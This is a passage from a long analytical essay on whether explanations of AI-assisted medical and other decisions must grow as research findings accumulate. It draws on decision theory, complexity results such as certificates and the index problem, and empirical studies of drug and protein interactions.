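After 500 decisions, the doctor has needed almost the whole file, although a typical decision took only a few findings. This is the most convincing version of the case for growth, because it does not require individual explanations to be large. But it depends on the decisions being independent. Real decisions resemble one another, and a doctor who sees 500 heart patients may use the same few findings for most of them.

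Good's principle also depends on the information being free. Wheeler recounts the standard view that apparent exceptions to the principle all involve a hidden cost of learning. Reading is such a cost, though an obvious one. If a finding takes ten minutes to understand and has one chance in a hundred of mattering, a doctor with a full waiting room may be right to skip it. A blog post, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion false as usually stated and examines what the proof assumes. One assumption is that looking does not alter the facts. A bank that asks all its customers whether they plan to withdraw their savings, for example, may start the run it feared.

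So Good's theorem is a reason for a machine to take every finding into account, as long as reading them takes almost no time or computation, but it is a much weaker reason for a person to do so. As the file grows, the machine can base its recommendation on more findings, each of which helps slightly, while the doctor has no more time to read. An honest explanation would then have to get longer or leave out part of the basis for the recommendation.

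### How relevance spreads

Good's theorem makes it cheap for a finding to count as relevant somewhere. Three things could make relevance spread as results accumulate.

Findings can interact. Suppose drug A slows the heart slightly, and so do the eye drops that the patient takes for glaucoma. Neither fact would change the prescription, but the two together might. With n findings there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to consider and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples:

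| Findings | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

Checking every pair among 1,000 findings would take almost six days at one second each, and checking every triple would take more than five years. There are about 10³⁰¹ groups of all sizes, so no machine could check them all.

These are counts of possible interactions, so the objection about possible and probable relevance applies to them too. Suppose only one pair in 1,000 interacts. Ten findings would then almost certainly contain no interacting pair. A thousand findings would contain about 500 such pairs, an average of one partner per finding, and with 10,000 findings the average would be ten. If the rate of interaction stays fixed, however low it is, every finding will eventually interact with several others as findings accumulate.

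The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed that when links of this kind occur at random, findings form many small clusters as long as they average fewer than one partner each. Above that average, a single giant cluster appears. At one link per 1,000 pairs, a file of 500 findings has only small clusters, while in a file of 2,000 about 80 percent of the findings belong to the giant one. Someone who began with the kidney study and followed every interaction would end up reading most of the larger file.

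For the explanation to grow, the rate at which findings interact must not fall much as findings accumulate. The rate might fall if new findings come from increasingly distant subjects, and if it falls in inverse proportion to the number of findings, each finding will still interact with only a few others. Effects may also weaken along a chain, so that an explanation can stop after a link or two. Settling this requires measuring how often and how strongly findings interact, not just counting pairs.

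New results can also create new decisions. Before anyone knew that a gene affects how fast the body clears a drug, a doctor only had to decide which drug to prescribe. Now the doctor also has to decide whether to test the patient for the gene, what to prescribe while waiting for the result, and perhaps whether to tell the patient's relatives. Each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts likewise left some mathematician to decide whether to read it. In the table of 500 decisions, the number of findings stayed at 200. If each new finding brought even one new decision, both numbers would rise together.

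More findings can become relevant as choices become finer. If each of two drugs can be given at ten doses and four times of day, there are 80 options, and a finding that the best dose is 10 percent higher than thought could change which one is chosen. But neighbouring doses often work almost equally well, so many of these findings will improve the decision very little.

### Results that create options

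The discussion so far assumes that the options are given in advance and that findings determine which one to choose. But research also adds options, such as a new drug or a new use for an old one.

In an illustration Dennett borrows from McCarthy, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and if the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the missionaries get eaten. The solution is a careful sequence of crossings. Somebody then suggests walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentioned nor ruled out. Dennett and McCarthy used this to show how people reason by tacitly assuming that other things are equal. It also shows that a new option can make an explanation useless, since even a flawless account of why one sequence of crossings is right no longer helps once someone mentions the bridge.

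In ordinary logic, adding premises never invalidates a proof. But a new premise can undermine the explanation of a decision, because the explanation assumes that no better option is available. Nobody can state that assumption in full, since it would mean ruling out every alternative. In McCarthy's discussion of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, someone proposes crossing the river by a bridge, then by helicopter, then on a winged horse.

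Defenders of small explanations can reply that the recommendation, at least, stays short. Its length grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so doubling the options adds only one bit. If research raised the number of treatments from two to 1,024, the recommendation would grow from one bit to ten and still fit on a label.

The explanation has to show why the chosen treatment is better than 1,023 others instead of one. How much longer that takes depends on what the other treatments have in common. If the patient is allergic to an ingredient in all of them, one finding rules out all 1,023. If each finding rules out half of the remaining treatments, ten findings are enough, and the explanation grows about as slowly as the recommendation. But if each treatment fails for a different reason, the doctor needs 1,023 reasons. The limit that de Oliveira and colleagues proved for two states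 of the world also rises from one source to 1,023.

Chemists tend to develop drugs in families, so new treatments often share the faults of old ones. This favours the smaller figures. But an unfamiliar kind of treatment would probably need its own explanation, and that kind is also the most likely to replace the current choice.

### Reversals

A single fact, such as a bridge upstream, can overturn a plan. In his Oxford talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) defines a *crucial consideration* as an idea that would overturn the conclusions people would otherwise reach about where to direct their efforts. It calls for a major change of direction rather than a small correction.

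One of Bostrom's examples is whether to vote in a national election. A citizen decides to vote in order to help the better candidate win. But one vote is extremely unlikely to decide the result, so the time would be better spent on something else. Then again, the result affects millions of people, so even a tiny chance of deciding it may be worth the time. But if the election is close enough for one vote to matter, about half the voters must be backing the worse candidate. Either the candidates differ little or voters are bad at telling which is better, so there seems to be little reason to vote. The citizen may feel that their own judgment is better than most people's, which is a reason to vote after all. But most people feel that way about themselves. These considerations change the answer five times, and Bostrom lists more.

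Bostrom suggests that making a small part of the economy more efficient might make the world worse in expectation, because the main effect of the improvement might be its contribution to AI. The person who made it would normally assume that they had done a little good.

On length, these examples favour the case that explanations stay small. Each consideration takes a sentence or two, and a later one can make earlier ones unnecessary. The citizen who ends up staying at home needs the points about close elections and overrating one's own judgment, but can forget most of the rest.

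The trouble is that nobody knows how many considerations remain. Suppose that n findings are still to come and each has an independent probability q of reversing the verdict between two options. The present verdict will be the final one if the number of reversals is even, which has probability

½ × (1 + (1 − 2q)ⁿ)

If q is 1 percent, the present verdict has a 91 percent chance of being the final one when 10 findings are still to come, 57 percent when there are 100, and almost exactly 50 percent when there are 1,000. In the last case, the citizen or the doctor could have a clear two-sentence explanation for a verdict with only about an even chance of being the final one.

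Anyone who expected this should already regard the two options as about equally good. The assumption that q is constant is also doubtful. Moscarini and Smith's result implies that reversals become rare very quickly as evidence accumulates on one question, and if q falls fast enough, the verdict settles. But Bostrom's considerations usually raise a question nobody had asked, as the bridge did, instead of adding evidence on the same one. Bostrom also describes *crucial consideration components*, ideas or data that are not crucial by themselves but have a substantial chance of becoming so together with others. A machine that tested findings one at a time would discard these.

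His examples come from decisions where people seldom find out whether they were right. A philanthropist who hopes to improve the distant future will not live to see the result, so a mistaken argument can go uncorrected until somebody thinks of a better one. Doctors, by contrast, can follow up their patients, and a treatment that has worked well in thousands of them is harder to overturn with a clever argument.

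## How many findings a verdict turns on, and how strongly they interact

A machine that tests findings one at a time will discard any that matter only in combination. The doctor's short list is probably safe if such combinations are rare, but if they are common, it may be wrong even though every finding left off it looked irrelevant on its own. Theorists have worked out how the length of an explanation depends on the way findings combine, and researchers in engineering, biology and medicine have measured how often effects combine in unexpected ways.

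### Two coins

Suppose somebody tosses two fair coins out of sight, and a player wins a prize of 1 for guessing correctly whether they match. With no information, the player wins half the time. Seeing only one coin does not improve those odds, because the other still has an even chance of matching it, but a player who sees both coins wins every time.

A doctor could face the same pattern. Suppose drug A works better for patients who absorb and clear it quickly and for those who do both slowly, while drug B works better for everyone else. If half of the fast absorbers and half of the slow absorbers clear drug A quickly, a test of absorption alone gives the doctor no reason to prefer either drug.

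Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, define complements and substitutes by what happens to the value of one finding when a person already has another. Let V(A) be the average payoff of somebody who sees finding A before deciding, V(A, B) the payoff with both findings, and V(∅) the payoff with neither. For a given decision, A and B are substitutes if

V(A, B) − V(A) ≤ V(B) − V(∅)

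and complements if the inequality runs the other way. For the coins, the left side is 1 − ½ = ½ and the right side is ½ − ½ = 0, so they are complements. Chen and Waggoner give an everyday example of each. A commuter who has seen a cloudy sky learns less from a barometer, so these are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because each says only a little about rain, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

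The same two findings can be substitutes for one decision and complements for another. *When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) uses a stricter definition, under which two findings are substitutes only if each loses value in every possible decision when the other becomes available. Chen and Waggoner looked for findings that are substitutes for every decision, and their answer was largely negative, apart from trivial cases. Nobody can therefore strike the duplicates from the doctor's file once and expect the shorter file to serve every later decision equally well, which is another argument for explanation on request.

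Interaction also affects how hard it is to choose which findings to report. Suppose a machine may report ten findings out of 200, which it can pick in about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways. If the findings are substitutes, the machine can build the list by repeatedly adding the finding that helps most, which guarantees at least 63 percent of the gain from the best possible ten. Chen and Waggoner show that if the findings are complements, no method can guarantee any share of that gain without trying a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the number of findings. This result assumes the machine can learn only what each set of findings is worth, not why.

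Fair coins are an extreme case, though. The table shows how often the player wins when both coins favour heads.

| Chance of heads | Sees neither coin | Sees one | Sees both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 100% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 100% |

One coin adds 8 points at both 60 and 90 percent, but both coins together add 48 points at 60 percent and only 18 at 90 percent, just over twice as much as one coin. The coins interact strongly only when the player can hardly guess how either will land. If 90 percent of patients both absorb and clear the drug quickly, the doctor can prescribe A to everyone and do fairly well, and an assistant that tests one finding at a time will detect that each test is useful.

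### Certificates

Complexity theorists count the findings a verdict turns on by means of *certificates*. Suppose a rule turns n yes-or-no findings into a yes-or-no verdict. A certificate is a set of findings that fixes the verdict whatever the others say. Kayal, Laplante and colleagues (2026), in *Certification complexity of Boolean functions*, describe it as the information about an input that is enough to determine the result. Here are the smallest certificates under three rules, with 101 findings:

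| Rule | Verdict is yes | Verdict is no |
|---|---|---|
| Any one positive finding suffices | 1 | 101 |
| Majority | 51 | 51 |
| Parity (yes if the number of positive findings is odd) | 101 | 101 |

Safety reviews often reject a drug if any one test finds a serious fault, and approve it only if every test comes back clean. The length of the explanation can therefore depend on the decision. Explaining a rejection takes one finding, however many tests were run, while explaining an approval takes the results of all of them.

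Real rules can fall between these. Suppose a regulator has 100 findings, from ten studies of each of ten risks, and approves a drug if at least one study of each risk shows that the risk is under control. To explain an approval, the regulator needs ten findings, one favourable study for each risk. To explain a rejection, it needs all ten studies of a single risk, none of them favourable. Kayal and colleagues use this kind of rule, which complexity theorists call Tribes, as an example. When the number of risks equals the number of studies per risk, the certificate grows only with the square root of the number of findings, so 10,000 findings would need a certificate of 100.

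Under majority rule, a person who can tolerate a small chance of error needs fewer findings than one who needs certainty. Suppose a doctor hears 16 positive findings out of 101 and regards each of the other 85 as a coin toss. The chance that the majority is negative is about 4 percent. With 10,001 findings, the doctor would need to hear 164 positive ones to bring the chance of error just below 5 percent, and 5,001 to be certain. Under parity, tolerating error does not reduce the number of findings needed, because someone who has seen 100 of 101 can still only guess the verdict.

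A dishonest adviser can abuse a near-certain certificate. If 51 findings are positive and 50 negative, the adviser can show the doctor only 16 of the negative ones, and a doctor who treats the rest as coin tosses will be about 96 percent sure of the wrong verdict. This can't happen with a full certificate, because no set of findings can contain a full certificate for both verdicts. *Certification with an NP oracle* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) relies on the fact that any certificate for yes shares at least one finding with any certificate for no. The two must give opposite results for a shared finding, since otherwise both could be true and the verdict would be both yes and no. A near-certain certificate has 35 fewer findings than a full one, but the doctor has to accept a 4 percent chance of error and trust whoever chose the 16.

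Majority and parity both have long certificates. A tally is still enough to explain a majority verdict, as it is for an election, and a few mistakes in the count would rarely change the verdict. Under parity, a single mistake reverses the verdict, so if each of 100 findings has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the verdict is little better than a guess.

### Finding a certificate that is short enough

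*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) proves that a machine can usually find a short certificate if one exists. The paper is about explaining the predictions of AI models. Its theorem treats the model as a black box f that takes d yes-or-no features of a case x and returns a yes-or-no answer. For example, the model could be a system that reads the doctor's file and picks one of two drugs, with the findings as features.

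They call a set C of features an ε-error certificate for x if

P[f(y) ≠ f(x), given that y agrees with x on C] ≤ ε

where y is a random case. In words, if the features in C stay as they are and chance decides the rest, the answer changes with probability at most ε. Let C(f) be the size of the smallest certain certificate, averaged over all cases. For all but a fraction δ of cases, the method finds an ε-error certificate whose size has a limit that depends only on C(f), ε and δ. The total number of features does not enter. A larger d makes the search take longer, but only in proportion to some fixed power of d.

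The method relies on decision trees. A decision tree tests one feature, then another that depends on the first result, and so on until it reaches a verdict. The features tested along the way form an explanation. A tree 50 tests deep can have about 10¹⁵ endings, far too many to write out, but any one case follows a single path of 50 tests. Blanc and colleagues show how to find that path without building the tree. A theorem that Clifford Smyth proved in 2002 implies that if certificates are small on average, some tree shallow enough for this method gets nearly every case right.

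The method also has to choose which feature to examine next. An earlier method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin adds whichever feature makes the answer most certain. If the answer depends on whether two hidden coins match, no single feature makes it more certain, so that method may include every irrelevant feature before it finds the coins. Blanc and colleagues instead look for the feature that, when held fixed, makes the answer least likely to change. Suppose each coin has a 10 percent chance of being tossed again. The answer then changes 9.5 percent of the time, but only 5 percent of the time if the first coin is held fixed. Holding an irrelevant feature fixed makes no difference. The method therefore picks out the coin, even though knowing that coin alone doesn't help predict the answer.

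This is the best reply I know to the worry that some findings matter only in combination. The machine does not have to test every pair of findings, but it does need a system that can produce a recommendation for each of thousands of altered versions of the file. An AI model can do this far more easily than a committee of doctors.

The theorem takes the average certificate size, C(f), as given, so it does not show that certificates are small. If the average is 3, at least 90 percent of cases must have a certificate of 30 findings or fewer, since otherwise the average would be higher. Blanc and colleagues add a practical way to search. If C(f) grows with the file, as it does under majority rule, so does their limit. Taken literally, the limit is also enormous. The powers in the proof multiply to the sixth power of C(f) and at least the 27th power of 1/(εδ), so an average certificate of 3, with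 ε and δ both at 10 percent, gives a number more than 50 digits long. The method may do much better in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

The proof also assumes that every combination of features is equally likely, which makes each feature an independent fair coin. Research findings are rarely like that. If 101 safety tests each had an even chance of finding a fault, the reviewer could reject the drug without reading any of them. Blanc and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of their work, but they do not think the result inherently depends on it. Smyth's theorem, for instance, still holds when the features are not fair coins, provided they are independent. But studies that share patients or a faulty blood test are not independent. The guarantee also leaves out a fraction δ of cases, which may well include the difficult decisions people most want explained.

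Finding the smallest certificate for one particular case is much harder. Blanc, Koch and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, even estimating its size to within a factor of nearly n is intractable, where n is the number of features. This is true even for a machine that can instantly solve any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

Cutting whatever is unnecessary from a long explanation is not a reliable way to find a short one. Suppose the rule is to avoid drug A if the patient is allergic to it, or if the patient has all nineteen of a list of milder problems. If a patient has the allergy and all nineteen problems, an assistant might explain the decision by listing the nineteen. None of them could be cut, because the other eighteen would not be enough to rule out the drug, but the allergy alone would have been. So a long explanation from a machine is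 weak evidence that the decision needed a long one.

### An answer of 30 bits and a proof of a billion numbers

In some problems, the explanation is far longer than the recommendation. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) consider how to divide L items among people when an item's value depends on what else a person gets. A left shoe is worth little without the right one. With 30 items and two people, stating who gets what takes 30 bits. They prove that any procedure for finding the best division must also reveal prices that support it, one for each possible bundle of items. With 30 items, there are 2³⁰ − 1 bundles, more than a billion.

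This result holds whether or not the two people are honest. When nothing restricts how items combine, someone who knows the values of a billion bundles can infer almost nothing about the value of the next one, which might allow a better division. Accepting a less than perfect division helps little, because guaranteeing anything better than selling all the items as a single lot still requires an amount of communication that grows exponentially with L.

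If the items are strict substitutes, meaning that raising one item's price never makes anyone want less of another, 30 prices are enough. Diminishing returns alone are not enough for an exact answer. When all the items are identical, an exact answer takes about as many numbers as there are items, but a close approximation takes only about log₂(L) bits.

Nisan and Segal's theorem is about auctions, not research findings, but it illustrates a risk for explanations. If findings could complement one another as freely as items can in their model, the recommendation would still fit on one line, but the reasons for it would be too long for anyone to read. This is a worst case, and complements often follow a simpler pattern.

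*Approximating Optimal Welfare in Complementary Allocation under Decentralized Information* (Essaidi, 2026) studies one such pattern. Separate agencies provide housing, medical care, food and so on, and a person does only as well as their worst-met need allows. Each agency can see only the need it serves. Suppose there are five agencies, each able to supply 5 percent of the population. For each resource, 5 percent of people lack only that resource, and the remaining 75 percent of the population lack all five. A planner who knew everything could fully provide for a quarter of the population. The agencies cannot tell the two groups apart, so on their own they can achieve at most a quarter of that benefit.

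If each agency also reports a single bit, "lacks mine" or "doesn't", the planner can see who has only one need and recover the whole loss. Essaidi's general guarantee is much weaker. In a population where perfect information would achieve 0.25, as here, one bit from each agency guarantees at least about 8 percent of that, and slightly longer messages raise the guaranteed share to one-eighth. Still, very short messages help a great deal in this problem, even though it is full of complements, because everybody knows the form the complements take.

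Conversation can also reduce how much needs to be communicated. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren, 2013) studies how to match n people to n goods when each person wants any one item from a private list. If everyone must send one short message simultaneously, the planner may match only a tiny fraction of the people who could have received an item they wanted. If people can reply over several rounds as they see which items are in demand, a nearly perfect matching takes a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of n. By analogy, a doctor who can ask "What if the kidneys recover?" may need far less information than a leaflet would have to include to answer every question in advance.

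### Systems whose parts interact weakly

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave a reason to expect that interactions are mostly weak. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with one another. Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* recounts his example of heat flowing through an insulated building divided into rooms and cubicles. The cubicles in one room soon reach the same temperature, while the rooms even out slowly. To predict a room's temperature, an engineer needs the average temperature next door but can ignore the differences between the cubicles there. Simon thought we might live in an "empty world", where most things are only weakly connected to most others.

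If Simon's idea is correct, the growing number of pairs would not cause interactions to build up. Suppose findings come in groups of ten, and each finding interacts strongly with the other nine in its group and with none outside it. The share of pairs that interact strongly is 0.9 percent among 1,000 findings and 0.09 percent among 10,000. Each finding still has nine partners however large the file becomes, so the giant cluster never forms.

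Simon explained this structure partly by evolution. A system that forms from stable smaller parts can survive interruptions that would destroy one that had to form all at once. In its teaching notes on the paper, MIT questions whether the argument covers technology that changes quickly, since people invent new designs and evolution has not had time to select among them. MS-DOS, an early operating system for personal computers, began with almost no hierarchy.

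Selection bias is a more serious problem. Simon warned that people might be largely unable to understand complex systems without a hierarchy, because following their interactions would take more memory and calculation than people can manage. If so, the subjects that people understand well are a biased sample. A machine with more memory may produce results about the systems that people gave up on, whose interactions could be much stronger than past experience suggests.

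### Where effects mostly add up

Engineers have collected a good deal of evidence on interactions through factorial experiments, which test every combination of several factors' settings. Testing temperature, pressure and time at high and low settings takes eight runs. The results show each factor's main effect, which is how much it matters by itself, and its interactions, which are how much its effect changes with the settings of other factors. Li (2006) examined 113 data sets from published factorial experiments in *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, and also published the analysis with Nandan Sudarsanam and Daniel Frey in *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments* (2006).

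About 41 percent of main effects were large enough to stand out, against about 11 percent of interactions between two factors. Two factors interacted about a third of the time when both had clear main effects, under 5 percent of the time when only one did, and about half of one percent of the time when neither did. That last case is the closest to the two coins, where each is useless alone. In these experiments, a search that began with the factors that mattered individually would have found most of the interactions.

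However, even at a rate of half of one percent, about 2,500 pairs in a file of 1,000 findings would interact even if no finding mattered by itself. The experiments do not show whether the rate stays the same in a file that large, since most tested only a few factors, which engineers had chosen because they expected them to matter.

Proteins, which are chains of amino acids, provide a test with many more combinations. Biologists have long debated whether the effect of changing one amino acid depends in complicated ways on the others. In *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, Yeonwoo Park, Brian Metzger and Joseph Thornton (2024) reanalysed 20 data sets measuring how well many variants of a protein worked. They added up the effects of single amino acids and of pairs, and adjusted for the limited range of values an experiment can measure. This explained a median of 96 percent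 of the variation between variants, and more than 92 percent in every data set. A tiny share of the possible effects accounted for most of the variation.

If a protein's function had depended on the parity of ten amino acids, single effects and pairs would have explained none of it. The study is therefore strong evidence against that kind of interaction, at least in these proteins. In a response to an early version of the study, Thomas Dupic, Angela Phillips and Michael Desai objected that the new method was mathematically equivalent to methods earlier researchers had used on much of the same data. They argued that Park and colleagues had only interpreted the results differently, and that the results did not show that interactions play a small part.

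This objection affects what the 96 percent means for a decision, though not the figure itself. Variation explained is an average over all the variants. Someone who wants the best variant cares about a few at the extreme, and those might be good because of an unusual combination that hardly affects the average.

### Antibiotics and clinical guidelines

Research on drug combinations gives more support to people who expect strong interactions. In *Prevalence and patterns of higher-order drug interactions in Escherichia coli*, Elif Tekin and colleagues (2018) grew disease-causing bacteria in mixtures of two to five antibiotics, chosen from eight drugs at three doses each. They tested 251 combinations of two drugs, 1,512 of three, 5,670 of four and 13,608 of five.

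Tekin and colleagues first calculated how much each mixture would slow the bacteria if its drugs acted independently, then looked for mixtures that slowed them more or less than that. They also checked whether interactions among smaller groups of the same drugs could account for the difference. Interactions became more frequent as they added drugs, including interactions that could not be predicted from the smaller groups. They noted that earlier work had assumed the opposite. If findings in general behave like these antibiotics, a file that explains every pair correctly could still mislead a doctor about five drugs at once.

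Dor Russ and Roy Kishony reached a more reassuring result the same year in *Additivity of inhibitory effects in multidrug combinations*. They tested mixtures of up to ten drugs on four microorganisms and found that the prediction from independent action remained accurate as the number of drugs rose. Both studies may be right. Tekin and colleagues counted how often mixtures departed from the prediction, while Russ and Kishony measured the prediction's overall accuracy, so frequent but small departures would fit both results. The size of the departures matters more than their number to a doctor choosing between two treatments, because a small departure rarely changes which treatment is better.

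Siobhan Dumbreck and colleagues (2015) came closer to real prescribing in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*. They took 12 clinical guidelines from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, each written for one condition, and asked what would happen if a doctor followed two of them for a patient with both conditions. For each of type 2 diabetes, depression and heart failure, they checked whether the recommended drugs interacted with the other 11 conditions or with the drugs for those conditions.

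| Guideline | Potentially serious clashes with another condition | Of these, with chronic kidney disease | Potentially serious clashes with another drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 32 | 27 | 133 |
| Heart failure | 10 | 10 | 111 |
| Depression | 6 | 6 | 89 |

The guidelines for the three conditions mentioned few of these clashes. Each guideline may explain its own advice well, but a doctor who followed two of them could prescribe something harmful without warning from either. This is good evidence that interactions are common in ordinary medicine, and that people who write explanations for one condition at a time leave them out.

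Chronic kidney disease accounts for 43 of the 48 clashes between a drug and another condition, so one question about the patient's kidneys would catch nearly all of them. The clashes between drugs have no such common cause in these figures, but each involves a pair of drugs, so software can check a patient's prescriptions against a list of pairs without the doctor having to learn it. Dumbreck and colleagues counted potentially serious clashes, not patients harmed, and one patient takes only a few of the drugs in question. The doctor may therefore need to understand only one or two interactions for that patient.

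### A disagreement with no single cause

Another way to count the findings a verdict depends on is to ask people who disagree what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people with opposing views on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a similarly drastic and permanent loss) by 2100. After long discussion, the concerned participants' median estimate was 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

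The participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their estimates. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close about 5 percent of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly 20.

If the two groups had disagreed over one or two facts that the next few years could reveal, a good question should have closed much more of the gap. The verdict therefore seems to depend on many findings, but there are other explanations. The decisive facts might emerge only after 2030. The groups may also have started from such different assumptions that they would interpret any fact differently. And because the calculation took one question at a time, it would have missed complements. For example,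 two answers that each move the estimates by one point might move them by ten together.

In August 2024 the institute published a related study, *Conditional Trees*, which tested whether a better search would produce better questions. Interviewers helped 21 AI experts and three forecasters with strong records build chains of events that would change their view of the risk, producing 75 questions. Eight forecasters then judged how informative the answers would be about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average question due for an answer in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. That is a large improvement, but popular questions are a weak comparison and eight judges are few. The study did not test how much of the gap between the two groups its questions would close, individually or together.

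### What to measure

None of these studies follows one decision while its file grows, as settling the dispute would require. A direct test would use a common choice, such as between drugs A and B, and an AI system that reads the file and recommends one. Researchers would hold a small set of findings fixed, repeatedly replace the rest with plausible alternatives, and ask the system for a recommendation each time. If the recommendation stayed the same at least 95 percent of the time, the set would count as a certificate. About 1,800 repetitions would estimate that percentage to within one point.

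They would repeat this with files of 20, 200 and 2,000 findings, added in order of publication. Certificates of 3, 3 and 4 findings would support the view that explanations stay small. Sizes of 3, 9 and 30 would mean explanations grow with the square root of the file's size, and sizes of 3, 30 and 300 would mean they grow in proportion to it. The same runs would show how strongly the findings interact, since researchers could compare the value of each pair with the separate values of its members, and do the same for a sample of larger groups.

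The alternatives would have to be realistic, because a test that treated every finding as a fair coin would repeat the assumption that limits the theorem of Blanc, Lange and Tan. Researchers would also need to check whether doctors who had read a certificate could predict which changes in the patient would alter the prescription, because a set of findings can determine a verdict without helping anyone understand why.

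A result in favour of small explanations would be easier to trust than a result against them. If the search found three findings in a file of 2,000 that kept the recommendation unchanged, three would be enough for that decision. If the smallest set it found had 300 findings, the decision might need that many, or the search might have missed a smaller set.

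## Whether many small explanations add up to a large one

Suppose researchers ran that test and found that every decision needs only two or three findings. A doctor could still have a great deal to learn, because doctors make so many decisions. In the earlier example, each of 200 findings had a 1 percent chance of mattering to any given decision, and after 500 decisions the doctor had needed 199 of them. But that example made every finding equally likely to matter. Suppose instead that 20 common findings, about kidneys and blood thinners for instance, each matter to 9 percent of decisions, while each of the other 180 matters to one decision in 900. An average explanation still contains two findings, but the total grows more slowly:

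| Decisions | Total if all findings are equally likely to matter | Total with 20 common findings and 180 rare ones |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 66 | 27 |
| 100 | 127 | 39 |
| 500 | 199 | 97 |

After 40 decisions, the doctor has met almost all the common findings. Between the 100th decision and the 500th, a new finding turns up about once every seven decisions. Overlap slows the growth a good deal but doesn't stop it, so the total still depends on how many decisions the doctor makes.

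### What a second decision adds

De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, compares two decision problems that depend on the same unknown facts. Every possible piece of information is worth at least as much in the first problem as in the second if and only if the first amounts to the second plus a separate decision, made in parallel, with the two payoffs added together.

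In the kidney example, a study that settles whether drug A builds up is worth 1.25 months of good health. Suppose the doctor has a second patient with weak kidneys, for whom drug B would give 5 months instead of 7. Without the study, this patient also gets drug A, for an average of 8 months. With it, the doctor switches to B in the 25 percent of cases where A builds up, which raises the average to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 5 = 8.75 months. The study is therefore worth another 0.75 months, or 2 months for both patients. A weaker study might be worth nothing to the second patient, whose prescription changes only if the chance of a build-up exceeds 62.5 percent. Because free information never has a negative value, though, adding a patient can't make any study worth less.

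The converse is more surprising. To prove it, De Lara draws on a known fact about the best average payoff a person can get at each possible belief. On a graph, each option gives a straight line, and the person always takes the highest line, so the result is a curve that bends upwards. Information is valuable because of these bends. If one decision gains at least as much as another from every piece of information, its curve must bend at least as much everywhere, and subtracting the other curve leaves a remainder that also bends upwards or is straight. Any such curve is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, and each line describes a possible option. The remainder is therefore the curve of some third decision:

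V_M(p) = V_L(p) + V_N(p)

where p is the person's belief, M is the decision that values information more, L is the other one, and N is the parallel decision.

The theorem supports the view that explanations grow. If AI gives people more separate decisions to make, no finding becomes less valuable, and some worthless ones become valuable. The liver finding, which was worthless for choosing between drugs A and B, becomes valuable once the doctor must also decide whether to order liver tests. Adding an option to an existing decision doesn't guarantee this, as Whitmeyer found.

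However, De Lara's theorem concerns the value of information and implies nothing about the length of explanations. Doubling all of a decision's payoffs has the same effect on the value of information as adding an exact copy of the decision, and neither changes the explanation. If 100 patients face the same choice, the kidney study is worth 100 times as much, but the doctor has to understand it only once. The total explanation grows when the added decisions raise new questions, and the theorem does not distinguish such decisions from repeats of old ones.

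### Summaries written before anybody asks

Suppose an AI system holds a million yes-or-no findings, each of which settles one decision. The system must write a summary for a doctor who will face one of these decisions, before anyone knows which one. Complexity theorists call this the *index problem*. Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), prove that the length of the summary must grow in proportion to the number of findings, even if the system may make random choices and some mistakes.

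A system that may make no mistakes cannot fit a million yes-or-no findings into a message of 999,999 bits. The findings can turn out in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways, but there are only half as many messages of that length, so at least two different sets of findings must produce the same message. These sets differ in at least one finding, and a doctor who needs that finding will get the wrong answer for one of them.

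Allowing mistakes helps less than one might hope. *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025), which needs the result for a different purpose, includes a short proof for a system that is wrong a third of the time. The same steps work for any error rate ε below one half. If n findings are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no, then

length of summary in bits ≥ n × (1 − H(ε))

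where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the uncertainty that remains about an answer with that error rate. For a million findings, this gives:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Shortest possible summary |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 bits |
| 1% | 919,000 bits |
| 10% | 531,000 bits |
| 33% | 82,000 bits |

A doctor who guessed would be wrong half the time, so 82,000 bits buy only a modest improvement.

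The problem almost disappears if the doctor asks first, because naming one decision in a million takes 20 bits and the answer takes one. This is the clearest argument for explanation on request. The saving lasts as long as the doctor never asks about most of the findings. At 21 bits each, about 48,000 questions would use as many bits as a complete summary.

Real findings are more predictable than coin tosses, so advance summaries of them can be shorter. If only 1 percent of a million pairs of drugs interact badly, a well-compressed list of those pairs takes about 81,000 bits. A computer could easily store that, but no doctor would learn the 10,000 pairs it contains.

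### Several rounds of questions

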